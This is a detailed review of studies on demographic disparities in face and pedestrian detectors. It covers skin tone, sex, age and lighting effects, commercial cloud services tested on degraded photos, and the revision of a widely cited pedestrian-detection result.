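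Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found the same pattern in classifiers that label photos of faces. Many fairness methods reduced accuracy for every group, with the largest loss for the best-served group. They attribute this to large networks already getting nearly all their training images right, for every group, so a method that equalises errors on those images has almost nothing to correct. In their account, the gap on new images comes mainly from what Chen and colleagues call variance, which more varied examples of the worst-served group would reduce. This explanation may not carry over to detectors, which may miss tiny and blurred faces even in their training images.

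Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group, which can't be improved by making results worse for other groups. They warn that recall alone is easy to inflate by allowing more false alarms. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold would do this, so recall for the worst-served group is more informative when the tester also fixes the number of false alarms.

Switching to a larger detector did more than any of the five corrections. The large RetinaFace's recall was 6.2 points higher than the small one's for the worse-served sex and 5.2 points higher for the better-served sex. Its disparities for sex and skin tone were also lower than the small detector's after any correction, although reweighting came very close for skin tone. Age was again the exception. A phone may lack the computing power for the larger network, in which case the corrections are more useful.

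Even small differences in how well a box fits can matter. Yang, Gupta and colleagues found that a face classifier was less accurate on boxes from a detector than on boxes drawn by people.

### Correcting the scores after training

Many companies buy a finished detector and can't retrain it. They can still change how its scores are used, for example by setting a lower threshold for the worse-served group. But the program would have to estimate the group for every candidate box before determining which boxes contained faces. If it assigned a lamp post to the worse-served group, the lower threshold could cause a false alarm.

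A recent proposal shows how awkward this is. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2025), in *FAIR-SIGHT*, adjust a detector's output without retraining it. They give each image an unfairness score:

score = prediction error + λ × fairness penalty

The penalty is large if the detector's confidence is lower than it should be for the image's group, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The method computes this score on a set of labelled images and sets a cut-off that only a small share of them, say 5%, exceed. When a new image's score exceeds the cut-off, the method multiplies the confidence of the disadvantaged group's boxes by a preset factor.

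The method guarantees mathematically that at most 5% of similar new images will exceed the cut-off. This guarantee follows from how the cut-off is set, so it would also hold for a very unfair detector, whose cut-off would be higher. The guarantee does not limit the gap in recall.

The method also needs a group label for each new image, but a single label can't be right for everyone in a photo of a mixed crowd. The prediction error compares the detector's output with a reference answer, which in their definition is normally the true boxes. Nobody has those for a new photo, since finding them is the purpose of the detector.

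Predicting the group inside the network removes some of this difficulty. Attribute-attended learning also predicts a group before determining whether a box contains a face, but the prediction is graded, and the network can learn to ignore it when it doesn't help.

### Balanced data and difficult photos

In *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), Mittal, Thakral and colleagues built a separate labelled set, F2LA, and tested four finished detectors on it. They measured disparity as Moussi and colleagues did. At a required IoU of 0.6, the skin tone disparity was 8.4 points for MTCNN, an older neural detector, 7.0 for RetinaFace and 5.9 for BlazeFace.

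They then fine-tuned MTCNN on F2LA images. A training set balanced by age reduced the age disparity from 6.1 to 3.2 points, and one balanced by skin tone reduced the skin tone disparity from 8.4 to 5.6 points.

Some of the improvement may come from something other than balance. Fine-tuning on the complete F2LA training set raised MTCNN's detection accuracy by more than 20%, a large gain for a detector already trained to find faces. One likely reason is that datasets draw their boxes differently. WIDER FACE boxes run from forehead to chin, for example, and Yang, Luo and colleagues adjusted other detectors' boxes to fit that style before scoring them. A detector trained on another style can find a face and still fail at an IoU of 0.6. Fine-tuning corrects this for every group, and if the mismatch had affected some groups more than others, the disparity would shrink too.

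Research on face recognition has also found that balanced training data leaves a gap between groups. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* attributes this to extreme scores, since balancing can bring the groups' average scores closer together, but errors come from the few pairs of photos with unusually high scores. Detectors miss faces with unusually low scores, so balancing could have a similar limit in detection.

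F2LA also has labels for conditions unrelated to a person's group, such as lighting and the direction a face is turned. These are possible confounders. If one group's photos are more often dark or taken from the side, its recall will be lower for that reason. The F2LA results show that such effects can be large. In bright light, BlazeFace found 50% of the faces, MTCNN 57.14%, and RetinaFace and a fourth detector, DSFD, 92.86% each. These percentages match 7, 8, 13 and 13 out of 14, so there may have been only 14 such faces. Splitting them further by skin tone would leave very few faces to compare.

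### Do detectors miss men or women more often?

In both F2LA and WIDER-FAIR, detectors missed men more often. Menezes, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Face Detection*, found the reverse. All five detectors they tested had a high risk of missing women and people aged 46 to 85. For four of the five, the risk was highest for people with dark skin.

The images were very different. Menezes and colleagues used frames from Casual Conversations, a Facebook collection of videos, while WIDER-FAIR contains web photos of public events. Their 550,000 frames came from only about 365 people, roughly 1,500 frames each. If a detector fails on one woman because of her hair or the lighting, it may fail on hundreds of her frames. The effective sample size is therefore much closer to 365 than to 550,000, and a few difficult videos could shift the result for either sex.

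How people appear in photos can matter more than their share of the training data. In the Amazon team's results, RetinaFace did best on people aged 18 and under, even though they made up little of the training set. Yang, Gupta and colleagues think this is because the photos often show young people in the centre, in clean portraits. Something similar could favour women in one collection and men in another. The kiosk study is another reason to be cautious about differences between the sexes. Men failed twice as often there, but sex no longer helped predict failures once the model included skin lightness, glasses, head coverings and age.

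The studies agree much more about skin tone and ethnicity. Detectors did worse on darker-skinned or Black people in WIDER-FAIR and when assessed with the Amazon team's labels, as did most of the detectors that Menezes and colleagues tested. Ferreira, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, also found higher error rates for Black people, among both men and women. These studies used different detectors and images ranging from event photos to videos of volunteers, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to one photo collection.

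## Commercial face detection services tested on degraded photos

Many companies that use face detection don't train their own detector. They send each photo to a cloud service run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which returns a box around each face it finds. Outsiders can't see how these detectors work or which photos they were trained on, but anyone with an account can test a service by sending it photos and recording the results. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested services this way in May 2021 with about five million deliberately degraded photos. They found that degradation affected the results most for older people, men, people with darker skin and people in dim light.

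### Five million altered photos

The researchers selected 66,662 photos from four public collections, including at most 1,500 with any one combination of labels, such as darker-skinned women aged 19 to 45 in bright light.

| Collection | Photos used | What they show | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 14,919 | One cropped face | People judged age and sex from the photo |
| Casual Conversations | 21,444 | One frame from each video of an actor | Actors gave their own age and gender; annotators rated skin type and lighting |
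| MIAP (from Google) | 8,194 | Whole scenes, sometimes with several people | Annotators judged age group and gender |
| UTKFace | 22,105 | One main face | A program estimated age, sex and ethnicity, and people checked its answers |

They then made 75 altered copies of each photo, using 15 effects at five strengths. The effects came from ImageNet-C, an existing test of how well image classifiers work on poor pictures. Three add noise, the random speckle that cameras produce in low light. Four blur the photo, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in daylight. The other four change the contrast, warp small areas, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG file. Sending the originals and all the copies to the three services cost about $17,500.

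### Changes instead of misses

None of the collections has true boxes around the faces, so the researchers couldn't calculate miss rates as the kiosk study did. Instead, they compared each service's output on an altered photo with its own output on the clean one:

error = 1 if the number of faces found in the two photos differs, and 0 if it is the same

A group's error rate is the average over all its altered photos. Suppose a service finds one face in a clean photo. In the 75 altered copies, it finds one face in 68, no faces in 6 and two faces in 1. The 7 copies where the count differs from the clean photo's are errors, so the photo's error rate is 7 out of 75, or 9.3%.

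The error measure uses only the number of boxes, so a false alarm counts the same as a missed face. If a service misses the only face in a photo but puts a box on a lamp post, the count is still one and no error is recorded. To check this measure, Dooley and colleagues drew boxes around the real faces in 772 photos and calculated the precision of each service's output. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91, so the count was a reasonable substitute.

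This method isolates the effect of the degradation. The person, pose and background are the same in both photos, so a change in the count must come from the alteration. But a face the service missed in the clean photo can't count as an error when the service misses it again in the degraded one, which can make the results misleading.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Photos, each with one face | 1,000 | 1,000 |
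| Faces found in the clean photos | 990 | 850 |
| Of these, faces lost in the altered photos | 99 | 85 |
| Miss rate on the altered photos | 10.9% | 23.5% |
| Error rate by the researchers' measure | 9.9% | 8.5% |

The service misses more than twice as many people in group B, yet group B has the lower error rate. The rate is lower because the service loses a tenth of the faces it had originally found in each group, and it had found fewer in group B.

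The distortion in the real study was probably much smaller, at least outside MIAP, because most of the photos show one large face. Adience also contains only faces that an older detector had found. Still, the study's error rates measure how sensitive a service is to degradation, so two groups could have the same error rate but very different miss rates.

### Results by group

The table gives the average error rates of the three services together.

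| Comparison | Collection | Lower error rate | Higher error rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Casual Conversations | 7.8% (bright) | 12.5% (dim) | 4.7 points | 1.60 |
| Skin type | Casual Conversations | 8.5% (lighter) | 9.7% (darker) | 1.2 points | 1.14 |
| Gender | Casual Conversations | 8.9% (women) | 9.6% (men) | 0.7 points | 1.08 |
| Gender | MIAP | 13.7% (women) | 15.4% (men) | 1.7 points | 1.12 |
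| Gender | Adience | 18.8% (women) | 19.8% (men) | 1.0 points | 1.05 |

In UTKFace, men and women both had error rates of about 9%.

Age had a more consistent effect. In a regression that accounted for the other labels, the oldest group had 33% to 46% higher odds of an error than the youngest, depending on the collection. In MIAP and UTKFace, though, the middle age group had the lowest odds of an error.

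The result for gender does not necessarily contradict Menezes and colleagues, who also used Casual Conversations and found that detectors were more likely to miss women, because the two studies measured different things. A detector could miss more women in the original footage and still lose more men when noise is added. The studies also tested different detectors, which may also explain some of the difference.

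All these averages depend on the mix of effects. Zoom blur, which imitates a camera moving quickly towards its subject, changed Amazon's face count in 43% of the altered Casual Conversations photos. Because the 15 effects have equal weight, zoom blur alone adds nearly 3 percentage points to Amazon's average error rate. A bank that checks selfies would rarely receive such photos, so it would learn more from the results for noise and JPEG compression.

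The paper describes most of the differences as statistically significant, but its regressions treat each altered copy as independent evidence. The 75 copies of a photo all show the same face, and Casual Conversations also has many videos of each person. For example, 64 people who chose "other" or gave no gender account for 966 of the frames, about 15 each. The true margins of error are therefore wider than the paper calculates.

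### 1.2 points or 15% more

The error rate was 1.2 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people, or 12 more errors per thousand altered photos. That is a relative increase of about 15% (14% if calculated from the rounded rates).

The difference is more useful for estimating how many people a problem affects. If a company processed 100,000 similarly degraded photos from each group, it could expect about 9,700 errors for darker-skinned people and 8,500 for lighter-skinned people. The degradation would cause most of the errors in both groups, so making the detector less sensitive to it would prevent far more errors than closing the gap between the groups.

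The ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall. It also implies that about 12% of the darker-skinned group's errors would not have happened at the lighter-skinned group's rate. But it doesn't show how common the errors are. Rates of 0.085% and 0.097% would give the same 14%, though they differ by about one error per 10,000 photos.

The paper also reports larger increases, roughly 25% for darker skin in the caption of its summary chart and 20% to 60% for the four characteristics in its conclusion. The overall error rates for skin type don't support an increase as high as 25%.

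Some subgroups had larger gaps. Among men aged 19 to 45, the services made 35% more errors on those with darker skin than on those with lighter skin. The gap was much smaller at older ages, and among women aged 45 to 64 it wasn't statistically significant.

### How much of the skin type gap is lighting?

Lighting could explain more than half of the 1.2-point difference. The paper's counts show that 36% of the frames of darker-skinned people were dim, compared with 21% of the frames of lighter-skinned people. If every frame had the average error rate for its lighting, regardless of skin type, the error rate would be 9.5% for the darker-skinned group and 8.8% for the lighter-skinned group, a difference of 0.7 points.

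The overall error rates imply that darker-skinned people had about 16% higher odds of an error than lighter-skinned people. The gap was smaller among frames with similar lighting, at 9% in bright frames and 3% in dim ones.

The imbalance was especially large among men aged 19 to 45. Half of the darker-skinned men's frames were dim, compared with 24% of the lighter-skinned men's. At the average error rates for bright and dim frames, this difference would produce about 13% more errors for darker-skinned men. They actually had 35% more, so lighting probably explains only part of the gap.

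The labels may not fully separate the effects of lighting and skin tone. Annotators rated the lighting from the video, and they may have been more likely to call a scene dim if the person had dark skin. In that case, comparing frames with the same lighting label would hide some of the effect of skin tone.

Skin tone could also matter under identical lighting, because the contrast between eyes and cheeks is weaker on a darker face and random noise may obscure it more easily. Dooley and colleagues did not test this or any other cause.

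### Academic detectors and a changed conclusion

The 2021 paper tested only commercial services, so it couldn't show whether other detectors had the same weaknesses. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) added MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face, three academic detectors with high scores on WIDER FACE.

They also replaced the face count with AP, averaged over ten IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, and treated the boxes from the clean photo as the true ones. AP can change when a box moves. If noise moves a box sideways by a fifth of its width, the face count stays the same, but the IoU of 0.67 meets only four of the ten cut-offs, so the AP for that photo is 40%. Faces missed in the clean photo are still a problem, because if a detector finds one only in the altered copy, AP treats the correct box as a false alarm.

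Most of the differences between groups remained. All six detectors did worse on darker-skinned people, and all did worse on the oldest group than on middle-aged people in every collection compared by age. Detectors did worse on men in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and worse on women in 4. Dooley and colleagues suggest that hair may contribute, since it changes how large a person's head appears, but they had no data to test this. The first version had found a small difference by skin type in dim light, but that difference disappeared.

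The conclusion about commercial services changed more. An intermediate paper from January 2022, *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, concluded that in every comparison at least one academic detector was no more biased than any commercial service. The extension, published later that year, found no systematic difference in bias between academic and commercial detectors.

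The extension's conclusion is safer. In the January paper, the academic detector with the smallest gap varied across comparisons, but a developer has to choose one detector for everyone. A detector with a small gap can also perform poorly. TinaFace had the smallest gap between men and women on Adience, but its AP was 54.9%, compared with 82.5% to 87.6% for the commercial services.

Dooley and colleagues also argue that if the companies had invested heavily in reducing these disparities, their efforts had generally not worked. That is a fair conclusion about sensitivity to noise, but it is less informative about the companies' fairness work as a whole, because a company could have found many more darker-skinned faces in clean photos without improving its score on this test.

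### The services since 2021

These results describe the services as they were in 2021, and at least two of the three detectors have changed since. Amazon announced a more accurate version of its face detection in *Amazon Rekognition launches Face APIs version 6 for improved accuracy* (AWS, 2022), followed by version 7 (AWS, 2023). Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* list a new face detection model in December 2022 and none after it.

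Microsoft's detector may have changed least since the study. The researchers tested detection_03, a model the company released in February 2021 and described as its most accurate. It is still the newest detection model in Microsoft's list of updates, which runs to March 2026. But Microsoft's guide to choosing a model gives the older detection_01 as the default and describes it as not optimised for blurry faces. A customer who never changed the setting would therefore be using a detector the study didn't test.

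In June 2022, Microsoft restricted access to face recognition and withdrew features that estimated a person's age, gender or emotions. Face detection remained open to all customers. Since August 2024, Microsoft's detection_03 model has been able to rate a face's blur and exposure, so an app can ask the user for a better photo. But it rates only the faces it finds, so the ratings can't help someone whose face it missed.

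Amazon's 2022 update announcement and Google's update announcement give no results by skin tone, age or gender. The 2021 figures can't be applied to the current versions of these services, but higher average accuracy doesn't show that a gap between groups has closed.

The researchers published their code, which makes the test easier to repeat. The comparison by skin type and lighting may be the hardest part to repeat, because only Casual Conversations has those labels. The January 2022 paper left that collection out over concerns that its licence might forbid altering the images. A new test could also record how often each service finds no face in the clean photos. Three of the collections have one main face per photo, so this would give a rough miss rate for each group without hand-drawn boxes around faces.

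## Skin tone and pedestrian detection: one dataset, opposite findings

Cars that brake for pedestrians also depend on a detector to find them in time. Two research teams have used the same labelled street images to check whether pedestrian detectors do worse on darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2019 that they did. Li, Sarro and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors missed darker-skinned pedestrians far more often, but the 2024 revision of their paper, later retitled *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, shows almost no gap. The 2019 and 2024 results conflict less than they seem to, because the 2019 gap was mostly in how tightly the detectors' boxes fitted around pedestrians rather than in how many pedestrians they missed.

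### Labelling only the nearby pedestrians

BDD100K, a driving dataset from Berkeley, contains street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, taken in varied weather and at different times of day. Its labels include a box around each pedestrian but not the person's skin tone.

Wilson and colleagues cropped out each pedestrian and had annotators sort the crops into lighter skin (Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3) or darker skin (types 4 to 6). Annotators could also answer that they couldn't judge the skin colour or that the crop didn't contain a person. Because labels on tiny figures had proved inconsistent, the researchers kept only crops of at least 10,000 pixels, such as one 65 pixels wide and 155 tall.

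The researchers labelled the 487 people in the validation images, 387 as lighter-skinned and 100 as darker-skinned. For the training images, three paid online workers judged each of 4,979 people, and a label counted if at least two workers agreed. By this rule, 2,724 people were labelled lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned. The darker-skinned share was about 22% by the workers' labels and 20.5% by the researchers', so the two groups probably applied similar standards, though they could have shared a bias.

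The size cutoff also removed everyone far from the car. Someone with a 10,000-pixel box would have a box of only 2,500 pixels at twice the distance. Distant people are much harder to detect. Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, had an AP50 of 56.9% on pedestrians of all sizes but more than 91% on the large ones in each skin tone group. The study therefore can't show whether skin tone matters for the people who were hardest to detect.

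### Found, but with looser boxes

Wilson and colleagues tested eight ready-made detectors, pairing Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN each with four different backbones, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. All eight were trained on MS COCO, a large collection of general photos, not on BDD100K. The table gives their average scores.

| Average of eight detectors | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap in AP |
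|---|---|---|---|
| AP50, everyone labelled | 92.0% | 91.4% | 0.6 points |
| AP75, everyone labelled | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 points |
| AP50, without partly hidden people | 94.9% | 94.8% | 0.1 points |
| AP75, without partly hidden people | 74.6% | 62.1% | 12.5 points |

All eight detectors had a higher AP75 for lighter-skinned people, by 6.3 to 16.4 points. At AP50, two of the eight scored slightly higher for darker-skinned people.

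A detector's AP can't exceed its highest recall, because precision is never above 1. An average AP50 of 91.4% for darker-skinned people therefore means the detectors drew an acceptable box for at least about 91% of them, counting boxes of any confidence. So the detectors located most people in both groups, but their boxes fitted darker-skinned people less tightly.

Some of the mismatch may come from differences in how the two datasets draw boxes. Wilson and colleagues note that a BDD100K box often includes a person's umbrella or suitcase, while COCO treats these as separate objects. Suppose a pedestrian is 60 pixels wide, or 85 with a suitcase. A detector trained on COCO could box the person perfectly, but its box would have an IoU of only 0.71 with the BDD100K box, which counts as a match for AP50 but not for AP75.

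Faster R-CNN had an AP75 gap of 9.5 points when the researchers trained it on COCO and 6.3 points when they trained it on BDD100K. Differences in how annotators drew the bounding boxes could explain part of that change, but only if darker-skinned pedestrians in these images more often carried objects that affect how the boxes are drawn. Nobody checked whether they did.

### Occlusion, night and chance

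The AP75 gap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points, when Wilson and colleagues removed partly hidden people from the test. This suggests that the gap didn't arise because darker-skinned people were more often partly hidden behind others on crowded pavements, which would have made their boxes fit less well.

Time of day doesn't explain the gap either. With the detector trained on BDD100K, daytime AP75 was 63.9% for lighter-skinned people and 58.4% for darker-skinned people, a gap of 5.5 points. At night, AP75 was higher for darker-skinned people (53.2%, against 41.7% for lighter-skinned people), but only 15 of the people at night had darker skin. Darker-skinned people were also no more likely to appear at night (17%, against 19% of lighter-skinned people). Still, time of day is a crude proxy for contrast, since someone in deep shade at noon counts as a daytime pedestrian.

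Chance is harder to rule out. Wilson and colleagues estimate how far a measured AP could be from its true value with this formula:

margin = √(ln(k ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here k is the number of detectors, δ is the accepted risk of being wrong and n is the number of people. For one detector and a 5% risk, the margin is about 17 points for the 100 darker-skinned people and 9 for the 387 lighter-skinned people. To establish a true gap of 5 points, the two margins must add up to less than 5 points. That requires about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, which gives margins of 1.6 and 2.7 points. The researchers knew of no academic driving dataset with that many pedestrians who appear large in the image.

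If AP75 behaved like a simple percentage of people, the 11.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the range would barely exclude zero. The AP50 scores were nearly equal, but the same rough calculation gives their gap a margin of about 6 points, so the test could have missed a difference of several points in how many people the detectors found.

All eight detectors were scored on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than results from eight separate samples would be. If those people happened to be hard to draw a box around, every detector would do worse on them. Wilson and colleagues found stronger evidence when they saw the pattern again in the training images, which have nearly eight times as many labeled darker-skinned people.

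### Giving darker-skinned pedestrians more weight

The training images contain about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people, so ordinary training gives darker-skinned people less influence on what the detector learns. To see whether this caused the gap, Wilson and colleagues retrained Faster R-CNN with a reweighted loss:

total loss = (α_L ÷ N_L) × Σ loss on lighter-skinned people + (α_D ÷ N_D) × Σ loss on darker-skinned people + (α_O ÷ N_O) × Σ loss on everything else

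Each N is the number of examples in a group, and each α is a weight the researchers choose. They raised α_D and left the other two weights at 1. They changed only the second stage of the detector, which classifies regions proposed by the first stage and adjusts their edges.

The printed formula doesn't quite match the paper's description. Dividing by N would give the two skin tone groups equal influence when both weights are 1. But the paper treats α_D = 1 as ordinary training, in which the lighter-skinned group has up to 3.5 times as much influence. On that reading, a weight of about 3.5 would balance the groups.

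| Weight α_D | AP50, lighter | AP50, darker | AP75, lighter | AP75, darker | Gap in AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 89.9% | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 90.9% | 90.4% | 60.8% | 55.7% | 5.1 points |
| 3 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 63.4% | 58.3% | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 91.8% | 90.8% | 63.0% | 57.3% | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 91.7% | 91.0% | 62.1% | 56.3% | 5.8 points |

At a weight of 3, AP75 rose by 4.8 points for darker-skinned people and by 3.6 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed without making detection worse for lighter-skinned people. The darker-skinned group's AP75 reached 58.3%, close to the lighter-skinned group's score under ordinary training.

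Reweighting did little to narrow the gap, though. Each figure is an average of ten training runs, and the runs varied enough that the drop from 6.3 to 5.1 points could be chance. The gains for each group are too large to be chance, but they may be somewhat inflated, because 3 was the best of the five weights on the same people used to calculate the scores.

It isn't clear why lighter-skinned people benefited. Giving darker-skinned pedestrians more weight also makes people in general count for more in training, relative to cars and background, so raising the weight on every pedestrian might have worked just as well. The researchers kept α_L fixed, so they didn't test this.

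### A 7.52-point gap that disappeared

Li and colleagues reused Wilson and colleagues' skin tone labels for the 3,513 people in BDD100K's training images. They measured miss rates instead of AP, counting a person as found if a predicted box had an IoU above 0.5. They tested four general object detectors (YOLOX, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN) and four pedestrian detectors (ALFNet, CSP, MGAN and PRNet).

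The first version of the paper appeared in August 2023, under a title that began "Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk". In that version, the average miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned people. Most of this difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which each missed 38.78% of the darker-skinned people (306 of 789).

In the March 2024 version, YOLOX missed 3.80% of darker-skinned people (30 people) and RetinaNet missed 4.44% (35 people). The average miss rate was now 29.71% for darker-skinned people and 30.15% for lighter-skinned people, so lighter-skinned people were missed more often, by 0.44 percentage points. The changes to those two detectors' figures for darker-skinned people were enough to reverse the original result, because they lowered that group's average miss rate by 8.7 points, more than the original gap.

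Both versions also give miss rates for dry weather, which show how little else moved.

| Miss rate in dry weather | Lighter, 2023 | Darker, 2023 | Lighter, 2024 | Darker, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7% | 37.0% | 34.9% | 36.9% |
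| CSP | 52.9% | 57.1% | 53.1% | 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Without YOLOX and RetinaNet, the average dry-weather gap in the 2023 version would have been 1.2 points instead of 7.4. Readers who saw only the average could not tell that it depended on these two detectors, or that Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often.

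The 2024 average gap of 0.44 points also combines opposite results. Across all weather conditions, the four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by an average of 2.5 points, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. The four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by an average of 1.6 points, but none of their differences was significant.

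It also combines detectors of very different quality. Faster R-CNN missed 3.3% of the darker-skinned people, while CSP missed 64.8%. Some of that difference could come from the confidence threshold, which the paper's definition of a miss doesn't specify. Still, a pedestrian's chance of being missed depended far more on the detector than on skin tone.

### What else changed between the versions

The 2023 version used the R-50-FPN backbone. The March 2024 table of detectors listed a larger one, X-101-64x4d-FPN, for RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. The paper doesn't attribute the new skin tone results to this change. With the larger backbone, the miss rates of Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN for darker-skinned people barely changed.

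The revisions also changed the results for gender. Between the two versions, YOLOX's dry-weather miss rate fell from 27.5% to 9.6% for men and from 26.9% to 9.0% for women. Both versions required an IoU of 0.5, so a looser matching rule can't explain the drop.

Several conclusions changed along with the figures. The first version warned that single-stage detectors discriminated against darker-skinned pedestrians in particular, based on results from YOLOX and RetinaNet, the two single-stage models among the general detectors. It also reported that low light and low contrast widened the skin tone gap. In the 2024 version, detectors at night missed 47.2% of lighter-skinned people and 44.0% of darker-skinned people, and low contrast affected the two groups differently depending on the detector. The 2024 version still found that detectors miss children far more often than adults.

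Li and colleagues don't appear to have explained the change publicly. The March 2024 results section presents the new skin tone figures without mentioning the old ones. The paper has been called *Bias Behind the Wheel* since April 2024, and its version history lists three dated versions but includes no explanation of why the results differ. The researchers have released their code, data and labels, so someone else could rerun the two detectors and look for the cause.

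The 2024 figures agree with Wilson and colleagues' AP50 results much better than the 2023 figures did. Both studies now show little average difference by skin tone at a required IoU of 0.5. Li and colleagues didn't measure how closely the boxes fitted beyond that threshold, so their results can't confirm or contradict the AP75 gap.

### The first figure still circulates

The original result spread widely within weeks. King's College London announced in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) that detection was just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians, and the page has no correction. Biometric Update repeated the 7.52 figure in *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions*. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the finding as a hazard, under *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian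 Detection Systems* (2023).

The university's announcement also went further than the experiment. It named unbalanced training images as a major cause, although Li and colleagues had tested finished detectors without varying the training data. One of the researchers, Jie Zhang, said she was "quite sure" that carmakers' systems had the same problem, because companies usually build on the same open-source software, but she acknowledged that carmakers don't publish the details of their systems.

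Researchers have repeated the claim since the revision. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, cite Li and colleagues for the claim that older detectors are more likely to miss darker-skinned pedestrians. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) also refers to a higher miss rate for darker skin, apparently relying on Wilson and colleagues. But Wilson and colleagues measured AP rather than miss rate, and their large gap was at AP75. The revised version of Li and colleagues' paper, *Bias behind the Wheel*, was on the programme of a software engineering conference in June 2025.

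### Which metric suits road safety

Pathiraja and colleagues prioritize recall over precision because what matters most for a pedestrian is being detected at all. Missing a person can lead directly to a collision, while a false alarm usually makes the car slow down or brake unnecessarily. Sudden braking can cause crashes too, so recall means little unless the tester also limits false alarms. Chen and Grant (2026), in *InsightBoard*, also treat a missed pedestrian as usually the more serious error.

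This is a reason to prefer miss rate at a moderate IoU, measured at the confidence threshold the car uses. AP50 is a weaker substitute, because two groups with the same AP50 can have different miss rates at that threshold.

AP75 is stricter, but its strictness doesn't correspond well to danger. Box fit can matter because a camera-only system may judge distance from the size of the box:

distance = focal length × person's real height ÷ height of the box

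Suppose a pedestrian 20 metres away has a true box 170 pixels tall. If the predicted box has the right width but is only 136 pixels tall, the formula puts the person 25 metres away. The box still counts as correct under AP75 because its IoU is 0.8. If the person is 60 pixels wide, a box of the right size but 10 pixels too far to one side would fail AP75, even though the distance estimate would be accurate.

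Wilson and colleagues had a reason to emphasise AP75, since it was the standard measure in BDD100K's competition. They found that detectors drew less precise boxes around darker-skinned people, so a car that estimates distance from box size could be less accurate for them. Measuring the error in estimated distance for each group would test this.

Confidence is another candidate. Pathiraja and colleagues propose averaging the confidence scores of all the boxes that correctly match a person:

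average true positive confidence = sum of those boxes' scores ÷ number of those boxes

The average score of a group's detections shows how close they are to falling below the threshold when fog or darkness lowers the scores. It has to be read together with recall, because the average leaves out people the detector misses. If a detector finds five people with a score of 0.9 each and five with 0.6, the average is 0.75. If it then misses the second five, the average rises to 0.9.

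All these measures score single images, while a car's camera supplies a continuous stream. Missing someone in one frame matters little if the detector finds them in the next, but a half-second delay at 50 km/h leaves the car about 7 metres less in which to brake. Pathiraja and colleagues describe the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car classified a person as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of where they would go. A test that better reflected the real danger would record how far away each pedestrian is when the system first detects them reliably.

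Such a test could also include the distant people missing from BDD100K's skin tone labels. Testers could measure volunteers' skin lightness up close, as the kiosk study did, and then film them at different distances, so nobody would have to judge skin tone from a tiny figure. Where possible, the test should use the whole car, because some automated vehicles combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and might detect a person the camera missed.

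### Newer detectors

Measurements since 2023 mostly use general photos, and their results are mixed. Pathiraja and colleagues tested DETR, a detector that can use the whole image at once, on FACET, a photo collection with skin tone labels. Its recall was higher for lighter-skinned people. But they averaged recall over required IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, so looser boxes around darker-skinned people could produce this result even if the detector found both groups equally often. When they used equal numbers of people from each group, they found no significant difference in the detector's confidence.

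*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested a newer detector, YOLO11-l, on the same collection. The detector's recall was slightly higher for darker-skinned people, and the differences between groups were generally small.

Chen and Grant also used BDD100K, with YOLOX as the detector. Its AP was 85.2% overall, 94.8% for men in daytime, and 59.3% for women at night. They list skin tone labels for 2,883 lighter-skinned and 847 darker-skinned people, but report no AP for either group.

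## Children and pedestrian detection

Pedestrian detectors miss children far more often than adults. Unlike the skin tone gap reported in 2023, this gap has held up across studies and datasets. Its cause is less certain. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, rarely appear in street images, and may move differently, but few experiments have separated these explanations.

### The first comparison by age

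Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, used the test images of INRIA, an older collection of photos of people in streets and other urban places. A public benchmark already had results for 33 detection methods on these images. Brandão labelled each person as a child or an adult and scored the methods separately on each group.

Children made up 7% of the 589 boxes. Of the 33 methods, 27 had a higher miss rate for children than for adults, including all of the best 24. The average gap was 4 percentage points across all the methods and 7 points among the best 24, which missed children about 1.4 times as often as adults.

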